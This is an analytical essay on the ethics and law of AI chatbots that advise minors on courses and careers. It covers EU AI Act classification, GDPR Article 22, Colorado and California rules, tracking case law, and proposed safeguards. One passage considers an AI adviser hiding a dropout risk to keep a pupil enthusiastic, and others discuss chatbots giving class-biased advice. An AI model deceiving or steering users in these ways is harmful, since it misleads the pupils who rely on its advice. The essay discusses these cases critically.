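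An adviser that told Omar about the 40 percent risk and let him decide did him no obvious wrong, though he might reasonably have preferred the safer course. If the adviser hid the risk to keep him enthusiastic, it wronged him, and would have even if he had graduated. Designers may be tempted to hide such risks because teachers' optimism seems to help pupils a little. But King and Mertens argue that people can deliberately bring about a self-fulfilling prediction only while somebody else mistakes it for an ordinary forecast. An adviser therefore can't overstate pupils' chances for their own good and be open about it.

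If a company improves its adviser by studying pupils who failed, it will learn from Omar's case, but it will never hear about a pupil whom the adviser discouraged and who would have graduated. Its corrections will therefore tend to make the advice more cautious.

Daniel is a contented dental technician who chose the job on a chatbot's advice. The chatbot would have suggested dentistry to a classmate with the same marks and richer parents. The welfare account can't settle whether the advice harmed him. He might also have been happy as a dentist, in which case Howard's test gives no answer, or he might have struggled, as some pupils do when they aim higher. Whether the advice closed off his future depends on whether he dropped subjects that dentistry requires.

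On the fairness account, the chatbot clearly wronged Daniel, whether or not his life is worse, just as an employer wrongs an applicant by rejecting him because of his surname, even if he finds a better job the following week. Daniel's contentment is a reason not to pity him, but it doesn't justify giving the next poor pupil the same advice.

### Steering by silence

An AI adviser can't be faulted merely for changing a pupil's mind, because all advice steers. Parents and teachers influence pupils constantly, and any list of options has to put something first. A pupil who gets no advice is steered too, since he will probably choose among the jobs his relatives have.

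However, the method used to change someone's preferences can make the change wrong. Millum points out that explaining the link between alcohol and cancer to a man may put him off whisky without wronging him, whereas hypnotizing him without his consent would be wrong even if the effect were the same. Adults have no right that others leave their preferences alone, so no such right can be held in trust for a child until adulthood.

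A rough test for an AI adviser is whether its advice would still persuade a pupil who knew the real reason for it. Suggesting an apprenticeship because apprentices earn money while they train would pass, but suggesting one because the pupil's father drives a truck probably wouldn't. The test is hard to apply to a chatbot because it can't reliably report why it gave an answer, but comparing the answers it gives to similar pupils can provide some of the missing evidence.

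An AI adviser also needs a reason for saying nothing. If it has evidence that a girl qualifies for a scholarship and doesn't mention it, it has influenced her choice as much as if it had talked her out of applying. Saying nothing is easier to defend when the adviser has little information. If it has no good evidence about her chances in physics, it can explain what the course involves and which degrees require it, without predicting how she will do.

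### Compared with what

Whether advice counts as harmful also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a group of pupils would have a 40 percent chance of finishing a degree with no advice, 45 percent with the counselor they would otherwise have had, and 60 percent with the best possible advice. With an AI adviser, they have a 50 percent chance. The adviser has helped them compared with no advice or the counselor, but has fallen short of the best possible advice.

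The right way to decide whether an AI adviser made a pupil worse off is to compare it with the counselor the pupil would otherwise have had. For many pupils, that means a few minutes of counseling a year. Comparing it with no advice usually sets too low a standard, because few pupils get none, and an adviser that is better than nothing may have replaced an aunt or a teacher who would have done better.

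Judging the AI only against the counselor a pupil actually has would be unfair, though. Pupils at poor schools often get the least counseling, so a company could give them worse advice than it gives rich pupils and still claim to have improved on what they had. The standard would also fall if schools dismissed counselors because pupils had chatbots.

It is too demanding to count anything short of the best available advice as harm, since nearly every adviser would fail that test and nobody knows exactly what the best advice is. Howard and Millum both allow parents to do less than the best for a child, because parents have other reasonable aims. A company has a weaker excuse when better advice would cost it almost nothing, as when its chatbot already gives rich pupils a good list and could give poor pupils the same one.

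It therefore seems fairest to judge different complaints against different baselines. Whether the advice harmed a pupil depends on what he would really have had without it, and whether it treated him unfairly depends on what the same adviser tells similar pupils. If the advice falls short of the best advice, he misses a benefit, and this becomes a serious failing when the company knows about the shortfall and could easily fix it.

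### What is different about minors

Children rely on other people's judgment for more things than adults do. *Special Agents* compares this to a client relying on an expert, except that a child borrows a parent's abilities to make up for many that the child still lacks, rather than for one kind of task. A 13-year-old who trusts an adviser in this way can't easily tell when the advice is bad, so the adviser has more reason to be careful.

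International law also treats children separately. Most countries, though not the United States, have ratified the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration," according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*. That wording allows other considerations and doesn't settle whether Daniel's interests lay in dentistry.

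Young people's values are less settled than adults', so advice given at 14 can help shape the values the person later uses to judge that advice. Early choices also affect more of a person's life than later ones do.

Many of the problems are the same for adults. Adults also grow attached to the lives they have, and nobody can observe how those lives would have gone otherwise. Some of the New York college students in the placement experiment were well over 25. Daniel's complaint about unfair advice would be just as valid if he had been 40 when he asked.

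Pupils' own wishes already count before they turn 18. Millum argues that older children can make some decisions for themselves, and that their present choices deserve respect as well as their future ones. If a 16-year-old understands that she has a 30 percent chance of passing physics and wants to try, that is a reason to let her, whatever she may later think of the decision. A 10-year-old whose parents are choosing a school has a weaker claim to decide, and needs more protection from a confident forecast.

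## What oversight suits consequential recommendations to minors

Suppose Nora, who is 15, gives a chatbot her marks and asks whether to take advanced mathematics next year. It advises her not to, and she follows the advice. The recommendation is consequential because many degrees require the course and catching up later would be hard. Most laws on automated decisions don't cover it. Lawmakers wrote them for cases in which a bank, employer or school decides something about a person, whereas Nora makes this decision herself.

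### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on AI systems with "high-risk" uses. Annex III lists four in education: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what pupils have learned, assessing what level of education suits a person, and detecting cheating in tests. According to Recital 56, lawmakers were concerned about systems that influence what education people receive.

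Nora's chatbot could do that too, but it is probably not on the list. In one example, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude a system that recommends courses to students based on interests and goals they enter themselves, because it only helps them decide and no school uses it. In another, they include a tool that assesses new students and recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class to their teachers. The teachers can overrule the tool, but it could still put students at the wrong level and damage their long-term prospects.

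The duties attached to a forecast therefore depend on who receives it. If school software tells Nora's teacher that Nora belongs in basic mathematics, the company has to meet the Act's standards on accuracy, risk control and human oversight. Those standards don't apply to a chatbot that tells Nora the same thing at home. The rules are less clear if her school requires every pupil to consult a chatbot before choosing courses. One of the Commission's exemptions covers learning tools that pupils use by choice, which suggests that a compulsory adviser might count as high-risk, especially if teachers see its answers.

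Classification also depends on the purpose the company states. The Act treats anyone who gives a system a new high-risk purpose as its provider. Few teachers are likely to know that their school may therefore take on the company's legal duties if it pastes marks into a general chatbot to sort pupils into classes.

Under the Act, a company can normally exempt a listed tool that does only minor work, such as sorting application forms by grade. It can't exempt a tool that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their abilities or interests. The Commission expects that education tools will often do this. The maker of a placement tool that predicts Nora's chances therefore can't avoid the duties by claiming that the tool only prepares the teacher's decision. But profiling doesn't make an unlisted tool high-risk, so the chatbot at home can build a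 detailed picture of Nora and still fall outside the high-risk rules.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The compliance company Secure Privacy expected a final version by the end of 2026. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Nora will have chosen her courses by then, so even the tool her teacher uses won't have to comply in time to help her.

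### A score that others rely on

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to face a decision that a computer makes alone if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply, for instance when the person explicitly consents, but the company must then let them have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Recital 71, which explains the article, contains the sentence "Such measure should not concern a child." The article has no special rule for children, and European data protection authorities have read the recital as a strong warning rather than an absolute ban.

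The Court of Justice widened the article's reach in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The judges held that calculating the score was itself a decision, because lenders drew strongly on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, since lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, stresses that the ruling rested on a factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

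The same reasoning could apply to school software. If pupils with a low score almost always end up in basic mathematics, the company that calculates the score can't avoid responsibility just because a teacher signs the form. A court would want to know how often teachers overrule the software. A European version of Wisconsin's dropout system might not be covered, because schools in Wisconsin were free to ignore the colors it gave students.

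Applying the ruling to Nora's chatbot would be a much bigger step. No school relies on the chatbot's answer, and she can still enroll in the course. Students can enroll even against a teacher's advice, as many of the Italian boys did.

Under other parts of the GDPR, Nora can ask the company what it holds about her and have it correct or delete personal data, such as an old remark that she is hopeless at mathematics. These rights don't depend on Article 22, which the Commission has proposed changing. According to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise among member states dropped that proposal, but the draft could still change.

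### Colorado, California and an old tracking case

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law covers software that materially influences important decisions in areas including education. This includes software that produces predictions and recommendations, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). The recommendation must influence a decision about somebody, however. If a school used such software to keep Nora out of advanced mathematics, and the law counts course placement as an education decision, she would be entitled to notice beforehand. She would also get a plain explanation within 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. If she instead dropped the course on a chatbot's advice, the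 choice would be her own, and there would be no decision by someone else to explain.

Colorado's new AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027, provided the attorney general finishes the rules by then, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay it. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the new law drops the earlier one's provisions on algorithmic discrimination, so a pupil who suspects that software discriminated against her because of her race would have to rely mainly on civil rights law.

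California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that give people similar rights over automated decisions about admission to educational programs. Businesses whose software wholly or largely replaces human judgment must comply by January 2027. Like Colorado's law, the rules would not cover Nora's conversation at home.

An American judge ruled on self-fulfilling judgments about pupils long before any of these laws. Julius Hobson, a civil rights activist, sued Washington's school superintendent, Carl Hansen, over a system that sorted pupils into tracks largely by aptitude tests. In *Hobson v. Hansen* (1967), Judge J. Skelly Wright found that the tests misjudged many poor and Black children, that the lower tracks taught them less, and that few moved up. He reasoned that a misjudged pupil was likely to achieve only what the school expected and so confirm its judgment. He ordered the city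 to abolish the system, a year before *Pygmalion in the Classroom* came out.

The case is a weaker precedent than it sounds. An appeals court decided in 1969 that the order applied only to the track system as it then existed, which left schools free to group pupils by ability in other ways. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that unequal effects don't violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection without a discriminatory purpose, so Hobson would find it harder to win today. The guarantee also doesn't bind chatbot companies, because it applies only to governments. But Wright's reasoning still applies to any school that defends its placements by pointing to how the pupils later performed.

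The broadest text is General Comment 25, which the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child published in 2021. The committee wants governments to prevent the use of automated systems to limit children's opportunities or development. The comment comes closest to covering Nora's case because it isn't confined to decisions that somebody else makes. But it is guidance rather than binding law, and read literally, it might also forbid an honest warning about a course that Nora would almost certainly fail.

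### What companies and authorities promise

Companies' own policies could fill some of this gap, but the ones for teenagers mostly concern other dangers. The extra protections in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexual content, but not advice on courses or careers. OpenAI also publishes tests of how its models behave with under-18s in sensitive areas, and could add one that asks for course advice for rich and poor pupils with the same marks.

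OpenAI's promises about college are more general. According to Jornal 24 Horas' *ChatGPT ganha ferramenta para ajudar adolescentes a escolher a faculdade* (2026), the company wants College Planner to make help available regardless of a family's finances and to complement counselors and families. These aims are sensible, but a parent can't check whether the company has met them.

A good reason to want outside checks is that a company can miss failures even in the areas it watches most closely. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on October 7, 2026, covers tests with more than 4,000 prompts. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents, and no parental alerts were sent. They rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s, although some protections worked, including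 its refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. If a company can miss failures like these, it could easily overlook biased advice about mathematics.

Education authorities have promised access and good data more than protection from bad advice. Zhang reported that China's education ministry bases its free planner on official admissions data from universities across the country. Wisconsin DPI published guidance on its dropout scores but let schools decide how to respond.

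### Duties that match the choice

The tracking studies suggest that wrong advice does lasting harm mainly when a pupil can't undo it. An adviser could therefore have few duties when a choice is easy to reverse and more when it isn't. For example:

| Advice | What it takes to reverse the choice | Suitable duty |
|---|---|---|
| Join coding club instead of biology club | A few weeks | Nothing special |
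| Take a college off the list | A minute before the deadline, often a year after it | Give the deadline |
| Drop advanced mathematics at 15 | A year or more of catching up | Name the degrees that require it and suggest asking a teacher |
| Borrow heavily for a private degree | Years of repayments | Give the dropout rate and a cheaper alternative |
| Place a pupil in a lower class (advice to a school) | A decision by the school | Human review, a way to appeal and a trial beforehand |

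Nora's chatbot could have fulfilled the duties in the third row in two or three sentences, but a company needs to know which subjects lead to which degrees. Education authorities could best publish such a list, and universities in Shanghai already group their majors by required subject. A company could easily follow the rule for a tool like College Planner, which has a defined set of tasks. But in an open conversation, the chatbot would first have to detect that a question about homework had turned into one about dropping a subject.

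The evidence for grading duties in this way is indirect, because no study has compared advisers with and without such duties. Official routes back can make a choice look more reversible than it is, as they did in the Dutch tracks. An authority that drew up the list should therefore count how many pupils return to a subject after dropping it, as well as checking whether the rules allow it.

The table includes an expensive degree because the effects of encouragement can also be hard to reverse. A rule covering only discouragement would protect Nora but not Omar, the invented student who borrowed for a degree he didn't finish.

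### No label without a plan

Schools could give a pupil a risk label only after deciding what help will follow, since the effect of a label depends on the response to it. Suppose a school of 1,000 pupils labels 11 percent of them high-risk, as Wisconsin's system did, but has tutors for only 40. The other 70 are labeled but get no help, which the school could avoid by labeling no more pupils than it can help.

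The best evidence for the rule is the drop in absences in the Midwestern trial, but it is moderate at best because nearly all the schools followed the procedure poorly. A state education department could enforce the rule by releasing scores only to districts that have filed a plan. The tutors are expensive, though the plan itself costs little.

A legal argument also supports the rule. US governments that treat people differently by race must show that this is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology told García Mathewson that the Wisconsin findings alarmed her for this reason. Preventing dropouts is presumably a compelling interest, but a label that uses race and doesn't help is hard to defend on that ground. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said a label could violate civil rights if no proven benefit offsets its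 stigma. He suggested using group data instead where it serves the purpose. A state could do this by directing money to whole schools.

One drawback of the rule is that a school with no money for tutors would identify nobody, so it might miss pupils for whom a phone call home would have been enough. It therefore makes sense to count a phone call as a plan, provided somebody is responsible for making it.

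A chatbot can apply the same idea without staff. If it tells Nora she has a low chance of passing, it can also tell her which topics to study first and how to check within a month whether she is catching up.

### Forecasts with an expiry date

An AI adviser could discard its judgments of pupils' ability at the end of each school year and make new ones from recent work, giving pupils the fresh start that a new teacher offers. Nobody has tested whether this improves pupils' results, but it would fit the GDPR principles that personal data should be accurate and up to date and should not be kept in identifiable form longer than necessary. By the time a pupil is 15, a remark about one bad test at 13 is probably out of date and no longer needed.

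An AI adviser could keep the facts that a pupil wants it to keep and drop conclusions such as "weak at mathematics." It shouldn't forget everything, because a pupil with dyslexia would then have to explain it again every school year. Companies could do this cheaply, and schools could do the same with forecasts in pupils' files.

Even after a forecast expires, its effects remain on the pupil's record, so the adviser would have to ask why Nora took basic mathematics before treating the course as evidence of her ability.

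### What would change the forecast

Another safeguard is to require an adviser to explain what would improve a pupil's chances and to show at least one option more ambitious than its main recommendation. Nora might then read that pupils with better algebra marks usually pass, and that her school lets pupils try the advanced course for a month. She could act on this information instead of just accepting the forecast. The Oakland message about advanced courses and the New York emails about high schools offer some support for this safeguard.

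The explanation can easily mislead, though. Suppose that, in the chatbot's records, 40 percent of pupils with Nora's algebra mark pass the advanced course, compared with 55 percent of those whose mark is ten points higher. If she raises her mark by ten points through last-minute practice, her chance may rise only to 45 percent, because the higher-scoring pupils were ahead of her in other ways too. The chatbot should present the 55 percent as the pass rate for those pupils, not as her own chance if she gains ten points.

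A more ambitious option can also be a bad one, as it was for some Dutch pupils on the border between the two middle tracks. The adviser should therefore show the option with its drawbacks and leave the choice to the pupil. If millions of pupils see the same ambitious options, companies would also need a rule like New York's, which requires an estimate to stay true if pupils act on it.

As a safeguard, companies could add an ambitious extra option to each list of recommendations at little cost, but they could also do this in a way that achieves nothing, for instance by putting the same famous university at the bottom of every list. An outside auditor could send the same request for a rich pupil and a poor one, and check whether the extra option is equally ambitious and realistic for both.

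### Challenge and review

A right to challenge lets a pupil correct a mistake before it affects her schooling. The GDPR provides one for some automated decisions, but a pupil can use it only if she knows that somebody made a prediction about her, and many of Wisconsin's pupils didn't know. Schools would therefore have to tell pupils about their scores, which could discourage some of them and would make a planned response more important.

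Confident families will probably complain more often than others, as they tend to with any school decision. If a school misjudges ten rich and ten poor pupils, and eight of the rich ones appeal but only two of the poor ones, even a fair appeals process will leave more poor pupils in the wrong class. A school can reduce the problem by reviewing every borderline case without waiting for a complaint.

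A stronger form of challenge is to let the pupil take the course despite the forecast. In the New York college experiment, even students with low forecasts did somewhat better when they did this. Most pupils who overrule a forecast will be unusually determined, so a school can't conclude from their results that the forecast was wrong for everybody. But it will get some evidence about a group it would otherwise never see in the advanced class. The school would need extra seats and some pupils would fail exams, though it could reduce the failures by letting pupils switch back during the first term without a mark on their record.

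People often suggest having a counselor check the software's advice. The counselor may know that a pupil's marks fell because her mother was ill, which the software's data don't show. But the counselor may also share the software's bias, as the experiments with identical transcripts suggest, and the family may then mistake the counselor's agreement for confirmation. Schools could lower this risk by having counselors write down their own view before they see the software's. The Commission was probably right not to let companies escape the high-risk rules simply by adding a human reviewer.

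Review also takes time that counselors don't have. At ten minutes a pupil, a counselor with 286 pupils would need about 48 hours a year, more than half the time American counselors spend on careers advice. Reviewing only advice that is both discouraging and hard to reverse would take under ten hours if it affected one pupil in five. A school that can't spare even that could ask the pupil's mathematics teacher to do the review.

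### Trials and public results

Before giving an AI adviser to all its pupils, a state or large district could introduce it at randomly chosen schools and compare what pupils do there with what pupils do at other schools. Such trials are most needed where schools buy their software. Liu and colleagues warn that buyers often can't rely on the performance a vendor reports, because the vendor developed the model for other people in other circumstances. They also point out that most such systems are judged on accuracy, with nobody answerable for whether they improve people's lives. Small districts can't run a useful trial on their own, so a state would have to organize it.

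In a trial, some pupils wait, perhaps for a year, and companies may replace the model several times before anyone graduates. The state could therefore test each new version on quick measures, such as the courses it recommends to similar pupils, and use the long trial to judge the general approach. Trials also can't keep up with the chatbots that pupils already use at home. A rule that covered only official tools might leave pupils using untested chatbots until the school's own adviser was approved.

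After an AI adviser's release, an education ministry or statistics office could publish what happened to pupils who got different advice. A company could do this too, but it would be tempted to publish only the accuracy of its forecasts. A useful report would include how many pupils dropped a subject after advice, how many later wanted a degree that required it, and what happened to similar pupils who didn't use the adviser. China's ministry already has admissions records and graduate surveys, so it would mainly need to add the recommendations.

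This kind of follow-up conflicts with the wish to delete old forecasts, because researchers may need them for ten years or more. One solution is to delete the forecast from the adviser's records and the pupil's school file, and let a statistics office keep the only copy, in coded form, until a fixed date. Some families will still reasonably refuse, which will make the results less complete.

### Pupils who would lose the help

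The best argument against strict rules is that they would leave many pupils with no adviser at all. Racquel Gibson, a mathematics teacher in Miami whom OpenAI quoted, observed that not every pupil has someone at home who can help with schoolwork. The same is true of choosing a college. If the law made a company liable for every discouraging answer to a minor, its cheapest response would be to refuse minors' questions about college. Rich families would still pay consultants, while the son of the Guangzhou driver might never have heard of a university outside his region.

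Suppose 10,000 pupils without a counselor use an AI adviser. Because of it, 500 of them finish a degree they would not have known about, and 100 drop advanced mathematics when they should have kept it. A ban would protect the 100 but deprive the 500 of their degrees. A rule that the adviser must name the degrees that require advanced mathematics might protect half of the 100 without harming the 500. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows why a rule should be judged partly by what it makes companies stop offering.

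High compliance costs could also favor the largest companies. OpenAI, with 1.2 billion users, can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a charity that builds an AI adviser for rural schools. A public list of subject requirements and a shared set of test requests would help small providers meet the same standard.

For these reasons, the distinction in the Commission's draft is a reasonable starting point. A tool that tells a school where to place a pupil should face the heavier duties because she can't ignore the result, while a chatbot she consults by choice should remain easy to use. But the draft treats a suggestion to drop mathematics like any other suggestion, and it would be better if it added a few light duties for choices that are hard to reverse. Regulators could start with duties that cost a company almost nothing, such as stating deadlines and required subjects, and add more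 expensive ones if trials show that pupils need them.
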